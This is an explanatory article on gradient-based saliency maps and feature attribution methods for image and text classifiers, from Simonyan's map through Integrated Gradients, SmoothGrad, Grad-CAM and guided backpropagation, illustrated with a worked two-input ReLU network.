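# Gradient-based saliency maps, and the explicit and implicit use of gradients in explaining image and text classifiers

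## What does a gradient-based saliency map measure?

A saliency map is an image or coloured text that shows a score for each part of a neural network's input. Each score is an estimate of how much that part matters to the network's output. For a photograph that a network classifies as a dog, the map has the same height and width as the photograph and is bright where the scores are high. For a film review that a network classifies as negative, the map is the text of the review with higher-scoring words shaded more heavily. The score of one input feature for one output of the model is called an attribution.

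Most attributions come, explicitly or implicitly, from the network's gradient, which is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input number. The original saliency map for deep image classifiers is little more than the absolute values of these slopes. Each slope measures only how fast the output changes as that input changes, but people tend to read the map as the reasons for a classification. Much of the trouble with saliency maps starts with this misreading.

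### From an input to its gradient

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, and produces a score, or logit, for each class. A final step called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If S_k is the score of class k, the probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k.

Between input and scores lie layers of simple arithmetic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network with m layers as

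f(x) = W^m φ(W^(m−1) φ(… φ(W^1 x + b^1) …) + b^(m−1)) + b^m

The superscripts are layer numbers. Training adjusts the weights W and biases b, while φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Convolutional layers fit the same formula because a convolution can be written as a matrix multiplication after rearranging the image into columns. φ is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has slope 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z.

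A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand, and it will be the running example:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
f = 2·h1 − h2

At the input (2, 1), h1 = ReLU(2) = 2 and h2 = ReLU(1) = 1, so the class score is f = 2·2 − 1 = 3.

To get the gradient one needs only the chain rule. Slopes along a sequence of operations multiply, and where several routes lead from an input to the output, their products add. Backpropagation is the algorithm that does this efficiently, starting at the output:

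1. The score is 2·h1 − h2, so its slope is 2 with respect to h1 and −1 with respect to h2.
2. Both ReLUs received positive numbers, so each has slope 1, and the values 2 and −1 pass back through them unchanged. (A ReLU that had received a negative number would put a 0 here and block the route.)
3. x1 enters both units with weight 1, which gives 2·1 + (−1)·1 = 1.
4. x2 enters h1 with weight 1 and h2 with weight −1, which gives 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 3.

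The gradient at (2, 1) is therefore (1, 3). We can check this by raising each input separately by 0.1. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 raises f from 3 to 3.3, three times the change in x2, while raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 raises f only to 3.1.

One backward pass gives the slope for every input number at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so finding the slopes by nudging each number separately would take that many extra runs of the network.

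Training uses the same algorithm, but starts from the loss, a measure of the network's error, to find the slopes with respect to the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the algorithm works back from the class score to the input. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) makes this distinction explicitly for text. The distinction is easy to miss. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* introduces the plain gradient as the gradient of the loss, although the procedure it then gives differentiates the class score.

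The gradient can change from one input to another. Around (2, 1), both ReLUs are on and the toy network equals the linear function x1 + 3·x2 − 2, so its gradient is (1, 3). At (2, 3), the second ReLU is off and the gradient is (2, 2). The score there is 8, whereas the linear function from (2, 1) gives 9. A real ReLU network has a vast number of regions where it is linear, and a plain gradient describes only the one that contains the input.

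### The 2013 map and its forerunner

Gradients were used to explain individual decisions before the method was applied to deep networks. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient of the class probability as an "explanation vector". The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strong the effect would be. Their example with iris flowers shows how explaining each case separately can reveal differences that a single ranking of features for the whole dataset would miss. Both *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica* differ from *Iris versicolor* mainly in petal area, but setosa's petals are smaller and virginica's are larger, so the explanation vectors for the two species point in opposite directions.

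Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers, and later methods start from their map. They began with a linear model, S_c(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight measures the importance of the corresponding pixel of the image I. A deep network is not linear, but it can be approximated near a particular image I₀ by a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) whose weights w are the gradient of S_c at I₀. To turn the gradient into a picture, they took absolute values and, since a colour pixel has three gradient values, one per channel, kept the largest. For display, they averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

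Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score rather than the softmax probability. Their reason comes from the paper's other technique, which synthesises an image that maximises a class's output. The probability of a class can be raised just by lowering the scores of the other classes. The gradient of the probability P_c also depends on those other scores. It equals P_c times the difference between the gradient of the class score S_c and the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the scores. A pixel with no influence on the "dog" score can therefore light up in a map of the "dog" probability because it affects the "cat" score. Most later work also uses the raw score. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the function to be explained as the logit.

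Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with steep slopes to lie on the object, and they tested this in a competition on locating objects in images. Because the map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they added a segmentation step. They built a colour model of the object from the most salient 5% of pixels and one of the background from the least salient 30%, and a standard algorithm used these models to separate the two. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. This is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, and it is evidence that steep slopes fall on objects often enough to be a starting point for segmentation.

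Text needs an extra step because words aren't numbers, so the class score has no slope with respect to them. A language model first replaces each token (a word or a piece of one) with a list of numbers called its token embedding, and the gradient consists of the slopes of the class score with respect to those numbers. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses embeddings of 60 numbers, so the four-word sentence "I hate the movie" has 240 slopes. There are different ways to reduce these to one score per word, such as taking the length of each word's gradient or the gradient's product with the embedding.

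The plain gradient is still in use. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, uses the gradient of the predicted class's logit as one of its two standard attributions.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Sensitivity is how fast the output changes if a feature changes slightly. Contribution is how much of the output the feature accounts for. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, who call the two "local" and "global" attribution, separate them with an example from investing. Suppose a model predicts the capital one will have in ten years from two investments:

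C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar is better invested in x2. If the investor has 100,000 dollars in x1 and 1,000 in x2, the final capital is 115,000, with 105,000 from x1 and 10,000 from x2. (The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, but its total requires 10,000.) It is correct to rank x2 first by slope and x1 first by contribution.

In a linear model like this one, multiplying each slope by the amount invested converts sensitivity into contribution. The amount is then an input multiplier, a factor that several attribution methods apply to a gradient. In a nonlinear model, this multiplication can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2, the only feature accounts for the whole output, but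 its gradient is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0. Several later methods were developed largely to fix this problem.

The toy network has a milder form of the problem. Judged by its slopes at (2, 1), x2 is three times as important as x1, but setting either input to zero lowers the score from 3 to 0.

Li and colleagues found the same gap in a real text classifier. They gave a simple recurrent network (one that reads a sentence word by word) the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The saliency map highlighted the second clause and almost nothing in the first. Yet the network correctly labelled the sentence very negative, and it confidently labelled "though the plot is interesting" positive when given that clause alone. The negative label must therefore have come from the first clause. Li and colleagues took this as a limitation of first derivatives.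 The map may well have been right as a measure of sensitivity, since small changes to the later words could have moved the score the most, but it did not show which words made the network label the sentence negative.

Taking absolute values adds to the confusion because it makes a word that raises the score look the same as one that lowers it. Ancona and colleagues left Simonyan's map out of their comparison for this reason.

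It is hard to test how much sensitivity and attribution differ in practice, because nobody knows the correct explanation for an image or a sentence. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying forecasting instead of classification. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables and known equations, and used those equations to compute separate reference values for sensitivity and attribution. They found that the families of methods measured different things rather than approximating a single true explanation. They also found that the network's sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physics where its forecasts were best. This mismatch came from what the network had learned rather than from an error in the gradient, which can be exactly correct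 for a model that does not match the world.

Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) argue in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* that gradients measure sensitivity by definition and do not necessarily identify the features that matter to the prediction.

### What a contribution needs, and how to check one

Computing a slope requires only the model and the input, but computing a contribution also requires a baseline, a reference input that stands for absent information. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a baseline, arguing that people who blame a cause implicitly compare with a case where the cause is absent. They recommend a black image for object recognition and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each token embedding. No word has the zero vector as its embedding, but they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so the zero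 vector represents complete unimportance. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image and a paraphrase of the sentence.

The choice of comparison can determine how much each input contributes. In the investment example, x1 contributes 105,000 when the comparison is an investor who holds nothing. If the comparison investor already holds 100,000 in x1 and nothing in x2, x1 contributes zero and x2 accounts for the whole difference of 10,000.

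Many methods that aim at contribution also aim for completeness, which some authors call conservation. It means that the attributions add up to the output, or to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline:

a1 + a2 + … + an = f(x) − f(baseline)

The two investments satisfy completeness, since 105,000 and 10,000 add up to 115,000. For the toy network with baseline (0, 0), where the score is 0, complete attributions must add up to 3. The gradient's entries add up to 4, but they are rates, so they don't need to add up to 3. Completeness is a sensible requirement where the size of the score matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums, but it is a weak one, since (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all satisfy it for the toy network. Wang and colleagues point out that completeness gives only one equation for as many unknowns as there are features, so every method requires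 further assumptions. Sarpong and Commey also conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution agrees with what the model does when someone changes its input or its parts. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it more ambitiously, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. An explanation can therefore convince people or help them make decisions without being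 faithful, so neither result is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because critics who look hard enough can find a counterexample to any method.

The usual test of a saliency map is to erase the features with the highest scores and see whether the model's output changes. But an image with erased pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, the output may drop for that reason alone. The size of the change also matters. The plain gradient is faithful by definition for tiny changes, but it can mispredict the effect of erasing a feature, even in the toy network. There, the slope with respect to x1 predicts that removing x1 will lower the output by 2 points, but the output falls by 3.

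Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) note in *Interpretability and Explainability* that many attribution techniques rely on gradients "implicitly or explicitly". The use is explicit when the method's formula contains the true derivative of the model being explained, as in Simonyan's map. It is implicit when the formula doesn't contain a true derivative but the result equals, approximates or replaces one. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an implicit case. It passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common version is a gradient computation with altered slopes at the nonlinear units.

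## Which methods use the gradient directly?

The plain gradient has several faults as an explanation. It measures how fast the output changes with a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to the output. It is zero wherever the output has levelled off, and it can differ sharply between two images that look identical. It also scores pixels one at a time, although people recognise objects by larger parts. Gradient × input, FullGrad, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM all use the gradient explicitly, and each deals with one or two of these faults.

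### Gradient × input

The cheapest way to turn a rate into an amount is to multiply each slope by the value of its input:

a_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. Computing this product takes one backward pass, like the plain gradient.

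At (2, 1) the toy network has the gradient (1, 3), so gradient × input gives (2, 3). These attributions add up to 5, but the class score is 3. The difference of −2 comes from the bias in the unit h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The score has slope 2 with respect to h1, so the constant −1 lowers the score by 2. Gradient × input leaves this amount out because the constant is not an input.

In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient × input attributions always add up to the score f(x). Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove this from the fact that multiplying the input of such a network by any positive k multiplies its output by k, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k at k = 1 gives f(x) on the right and, by the chain rule, x1·∂f/∂x1 + x2·∂f/∂x2 + … on the left, which is the sum of the attributions. Sarpong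 and Commey write that gradient × input is complete only for linear models, which is too strict.

The bias is not the only problem. A slope of zero stays zero whatever the multiplier, and an input of zero gets no attribution however steep its slope, so a black pixel can never light up. Shrikumar and colleagues saw what a bad local slope can do when they trained a convolutional network on artificial DNA sequences. A sequence counted as positive only if it contained both GATA and CAGATG. In the example they show, gradient × input missed the GATA pattern, even though the network had classified the sequence correctly and could not do so reliably without it. (Transformers cause the method further trouble because they contain operations that a plain ReLU network lacks.)

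### FullGrad

Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy for the missing amount is to report it. They treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The network then has no biases, and the result above applies to the enlarged list of inputs:

f(x) = Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

For the toy network this is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. One backward pass yields every term. In real networks the constants include those from batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the activations using running averages. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these constants were often much larger than the ordinary biases, so the part that gradient × input leaves out can be substantial.

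They also prove that an ordinary saliency map cannot in general be complete and also depend only on the linear function that a ReLU network computes around the input. For a network with D inputs, that function has D slopes and one constant, so describing it takes D + 1 numbers, and a saliency map has only D.

FullGrad also produces a saliency map for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides many small filters over the image, and the outputs of each filter form a grid called its feature map. The bias terms of a filter form a grid of the same shape. FullGrad takes the absolute values in each bias grid, rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. It treats the map of gradient × input in the same way, then adds all the grids to it. Because of the absolute values and rescaling, the terms no longer add up to the network's output. Sarpong and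 Commey list FullGrad as exactly complete, which is true of the decomposition but not of the map. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves call the map approximate. The map also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

Their tests mostly favoured FullGrad. They first tried blackening the highest-scoring pixels, but for several methods this changed the output of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, about as much as blackening random pixels. They switched to blackening the lowest-scoring pixels, and FullGrad's selection changed the output least, ahead of the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. In a second test, they deleted the highest-scoring pixels from a whole dataset and trained a new classifier on what was left. FullGrad's deletions reduced accuracy most. But on a task that depends on the signs of the scores (turning a handwritten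 8 into a 3 by removing pixels), FullGrad did badly with its standard post-processing, which takes absolute values and rescales, and much better without those steps. Its good results therefore depend partly on the post-processing.

For the flat function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, FullGrad attributes all of the output to the constant 1 at the front and none to x. The attributions correctly sum to the output, but they don't explain what x did.

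### Integrated Gradients

This problem is called saturation. By x = 2 the feature has already had its full effect, so the output has stopped responding to it. Functions other than ReLUs can cause it too. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the S-shaped functions used as gates in many recurrent networks are nearly flat at both ends, where the input can matter a great deal.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, collects slopes from the part of the range where the output was still moving. It works as follows:

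1. Choose a baseline x′ and draw a straight line from it to the input x.
2. Compute the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line.
3. Average the slopes for each feature.
4. Multiply each average by the distance the feature has travelled, x_i − x′_i.

With α as the fraction of the line already covered, the exact formula is

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturated example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

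For the toy network, the inputs on the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) are (2α, α), with α going from 0 to 1. The second ReLU is active along the whole path, but the first receives 3α − 1 and becomes active only at α = 1/3. The gradient is (−1, 1) on the first third of the path and (1, 3) on the rest, so it averages 1/3 for x1 and 7/3 for x2. Multiplying these averages by the distances 2 and 1 gives attributions of (2/3, 7/3), which add up to 3.

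Integrated gradients is complete by construction, meaning that its attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. Along the straight line from x′ to x, the output depends only on the position α. By the chain rule, its slope with respect to α is the sum of (x_i − x′_i)·∂f/∂x_i over all features. Integrating this slope from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the output, f(x) − f(x′). The integral of each term is the attribution of one feature, so the attributions add up to the same total. The proof also holds for ReLU networks, because it needs the slope to exist only almost everywhere.

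A computer approximates the integral by averaging over m points, which requires m gradient computations. With a zero baseline and m = 1, the only point is the input, and the method reduces to gradient × input, as Sarpong and Commey note. For the toy network, the attributions sum to 5 with one step, 3.2 with ten and 3.02 with a hundred. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. Checking completeness requires no further gradient computations, and if the attributions don't add up, more steps are needed.

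Because nobody has the correct answers for a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method through axioms, properties that any attribution ought to have. Besides completeness, they are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates this at x = 2.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
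- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal attributions.

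These demands are reasonable, but any smooth path from baseline to input, not just the straight line, gives a method that satisfies all of them except perhaps symmetry. Changing the path between the same two endpoints can change how the total is divided among the features, but not the total itself. In the toy network, if x1 moves first, from 0 to 2, and x2 follows, then x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 3, because the score is still 0 at (2, 0). In the opposite order, x1 gets 3 and x2 gets 0.

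Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always respects symmetry, though averaging over many paths can respect it too. The Shapley value, a rule economists use for sharing costs, averages over all orders in which the features could move one at a time. It gives the toy network (1.5, 1.5). Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with Integrated Gradients on min(x1, x2), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value splits it equally between x1 and x2. They concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to the Shapley value is the amount of computation it takes, since the number of orders is astronomical for an image.

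Srinivas and Fleuret find it counter-intuitive that Integrated Gradients can rank features differently at points where a function has the same slopes. Their example is a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1 and 3·x1 + x2 when both exceed 1. From a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking flips, although the function responds more to x1 at all three points. This is counter-intuitive for a reader who expects the attributions to measure sensitivity, but they fairly describe how much each feature contributed to the output's growth from zero.

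The baseline matters at least as much as the path. If the toy network's baseline is (1, 1), where the score is 2, x1 gets an attribution of 1 and x2 gets 0, because x2 has the same value in the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because an imperceptibly altered picture of a microscope could have an "elephant" score of zero, yet using it as the baseline for an elephant picture would leave traces of the alteration in the map. Higgs and colleagues see having to choose a baseline as an advantage, since the choice defines the question being asked. They also warn that in physical systems the average state, a common choice, may never occur, and that the line between two realistic states may pass through impossible ones. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*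 (2026) raises the same problem for weather forecasting.

Much current research proposes new baselines and paths for Integrated Gradients. Expected Gradients averages over many baselines from the training data. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls Integrated Gradients a gold standard but prone to speckled maps, and draws its baselines from the line between a reference and the input. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the path by moving the features with the smallest slopes first, to avoid regions where the slopes are erratic. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it, while *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) restores the image's main structures before its details. The comparisons in *FRInGe* (2026) include eight such variants, and there is evidently still no agreement on the best path nine years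 after the original paper.

The straight-line version is still in ordinary use, for instance on a text classifier in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026). It can help find faults in a model. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts molecular activity, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

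### SmoothGrad

Slopes that aren't flat may still be erratic. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer, gave them random weights, and plotted the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer, the slope drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, and the slopes at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated.

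Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by counting routes through the network. A slope is a sum over the routes on which every ReLU is on. A typical input switches on half the units in each layer, and two typical inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. Half the units that are on for one input are therefore also on for the other, so each layer halves the share of common routes. The correlation between the two slopes is 1/2^L after L layers, or about one in 17 million for L = 24. Residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, keep much more of the correlation. With batch normalisation and suitable rescaling, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of about 0.7 for a 100-layer network.

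This theory applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, so the theory alone doesn't explain a speckled map from a trained classifier. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) provides more direct evidence. They moved an image a very short way in a random direction. The first and last images looked the same, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest slope in the image.

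Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this n times and average:

a(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. At (1.05, 1) in the toy network, the second ReLU is barely on and the gradient is (1, 3), but lowering x1 by 0.1 turns the unit off and changes the gradient to (2, 2). With σ = 0.1, about 64% of the noisy copies keep the unit on, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients to roughly (1.36, 2.64). For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, so a map takes about 50 backward passes.

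Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They acknowledge, however, that the speckles might accurately show how the network decides, in which case smoothing hides something real. They also acknowledge that the method might work for another reason, such as noise affecting textures differently.

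Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad, with enough samples, is the gradient of a smoothed model whose output for any image is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that image. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs when averaged. Many people average absolute values instead, and the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed model. The signed map is therefore faithful to a model similar to the classifier, and σ determines how similar the two are.

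Smoothing does little about saturation. At x = 2 in the flat example, noise with σ = 0.5 pushes only about 2% of the copies below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is about 0.02. Larger noise would push more copies below 1, but it would also push more of them outside the input's valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range copies.

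SmoothGrad can smooth any gradient-based map, so it is now often added to other methods. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses it to clean up maps that trace a prediction back to pixels in the training images. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it, with 20 noisy copies, to agents that learn by trial and error. One offshoot, NoiseGrad, adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image.

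### Grad-CAM

A smoother pixel map is still a pixel map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take their slopes from the last convolutional layer instead of the input. Units in late layers tend to respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, and the last convolutional layer still records where in the image these things are, which the fully connected layers after it do not. The procedure is:

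1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer, where k numbers the channels (one per filter).
2. Propagate the class score S_c back as far as this layer, which gives a slope for every position in every feature map.
3. Average the slopes within each channel to get one weight per channel, w_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij, where Z is the number of positions.
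4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σ w_k · A^k).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, CAM, which needed a particular architecture. Its final ReLU keeps the regions that support the class and drops those that probably belong to other classes. Because its backward pass stops early, Grad-CAM takes less computation than a plain gradient map. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and Simonyan's gradient map on the same VGG-16 network by drawing a box around the region each method highlighted. With a single guess, the error rate for locating the object was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for Simonyan's map.

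Grad-CAM's drawback is its low resolution. In VGG-16, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14, so each cell covers a 16-by-16 block of pixels in a 224-by-224 image. Grad-CAM may locate a cat without showing whether the stripes or the ears mattered.

The averaging in step 3 is a subtler weakness. Without it, Grad-CAM would be gradient × input with feature maps in place of the input. Suppose a channel has activations of 4 and 2 at two positions, with slopes of 1 and −1. The products are 4 and −2, so the first position supports the class and the second counts against it. But the average slope is 0, so Grad-CAM drops the channel. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying position by position. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) shows when the averaging is harmless. Architectures such as ResNet average each of the last feature maps before classifying, so the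 slope is the same at every position and averaging the slopes loses nothing. In earlier layers the slopes vary by position, and this variation carries what information there is about the class. Averaging removes it, which explains why Grad-CAM maps from those layers make little sense.

Grad-CAM remains useful in practice. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on methods of this type and still treats the gradient-based ones as the reference point for the field. It identifies saturation, low resolution and uncertain faithfulness as recurring problems. Among the newer variants, LayerCAM uses positive gradients at individual positions to get finer maps from earlier layers, and Finer-CAM explains why the network scored one class above a similar one. Other variants replace feature maps with the image patches that vision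 transformers process.

### The same formulas inside language models

In recent years, researchers have also used Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients to score the internal parts of a language model instead of its input, to find which neurons or attention heads are responsible for a given behaviour. The direct way to find them is activation patching, which involves running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "key" and "keys", copying one component's activation from one run into the other, and seeing how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each of a large model's many components.

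Attribution patching estimates all these effects with one backward pass. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, write the score of a component H as

score = (h(b) − h(s)) · ∂ℓ/∂H

where h(b) and h(s) are its activations on the two prompts and ℓ is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two class scores, with the slope taken on prompt b. This is gradient × input with an activation in place of the input and the other prompt as the baseline. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to find the neurons that support particular tasks. A neuron scores high on the grammar task only if it reacts differently to "keys" and "key" and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference.

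Reusing the formula also brings back the saturation problem, so a component that matters gets a score near zero if the output is locally flat. The usual fix is EAP-IG, which again averages the slopes along a line between the two prompts' embeddings, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on EAP-IG because it can score every component at once. But an internal activation need not change at a steady rate as the input moves along a straight line, so the average slope times the total change is no longer the same as the integral. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes several competing versions of the method and points out that they need not satisfy the axioms that justified Integrated Gradients.

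*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, places attribution patching near the state of the art on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether the top-ranked components suffice to reproduce a behaviour. A month later, Arora and colleagues reported that their method, which learns its ranking of components, averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method repeatedly replaces the activations of low-ranked components with those from the other prompt and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original behaviour. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single step of plain gradient descent, its scores equal, on average, a weighted form of the older Integrated Gradients formula. The remaining steps optimise the ranking directly.

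## Which methods put other rules in place of the gradient?

Several well-known methods run a backward pass that resembles backpropagation but replaces the true slope at some of the network's operations. Most of the changes are at the nonlinear units. A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so its slopes are those weights. At a ReLU the true slope is 1 or 0. Researchers have replaced it with other values, some to get cleaner pictures and others to get attributions that add up to the class score.

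### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which patterns in an image excite a given unit deep inside a network. Their method, DeconvNet, keeps the activation of that unit, sets all others in its layer to zero, and runs the network in reverse. It repeats these steps for each layer:

1. Undo max-pooling, the operation that keeps only the largest value in each small region. DeconvNet records where each largest value was on the forward pass and puts the signal back there.
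2. Set negative signals to zero.
3. Apply the layer's filters, flipped, to carry the signal to the layer below.

Simonyan and colleagues compared this procedure with the backward pass behind their own saliency map and found that the two differ only in step 2, at the ReLU. Both pass the signal back through a convolution using the flipped filters, and both return it only to the position of the largest value in each pooling region. At a ReLU, backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit was off on the forward pass, while DeconvNet blocks it if the signal itself is negative.

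Guided backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU if either the unit's forward input or the signal coming back is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues developed it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) for a network without max-pooling. DeconvNet has no recorded max-pooling positions to use in such a network, so only the overall brightness of its picture depends on the image. For the higher layers, DeconvNet's pictures showed no recognisable structure, while guided backpropagation gave sharp ones. Guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures than DeconvNet on a standard network with max-pooling.

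In the toy network at (2, 1), the two ReLUs receive signals of 2 and −1 from above. Backpropagation passes both, which gives the gradient (1, 3). Guided backpropagation blocks the −1 and passes the 2, which reaches both inputs with weight 1 and gives (2, 2). DeconvNet also gives (2, 2) if it starts from a signal of 1. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet differ at (0.5, 0.2), where the first ReLU is off and the second is on. The gradient there is (−1, 1), DeconvNet still gives (2, 2), and guided backpropagation gives (0, 0).

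Springenberg and colleagues block negative signals because they come from units that lower the output being explained, as h2 does in the toy network. The map then shows only evidence for that output. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, a pixel stands out only if it has a route to the output along which every ReLU is on and every slope is positive. Far more pixels are therefore zero than in a gradient map.

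Guided backpropagation leaves out evidence against a class, which is also part of the decision, so its values are not correct slopes. In the toy network, raising x1 by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, but the guided backpropagation value implies a rise of 0.2. Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

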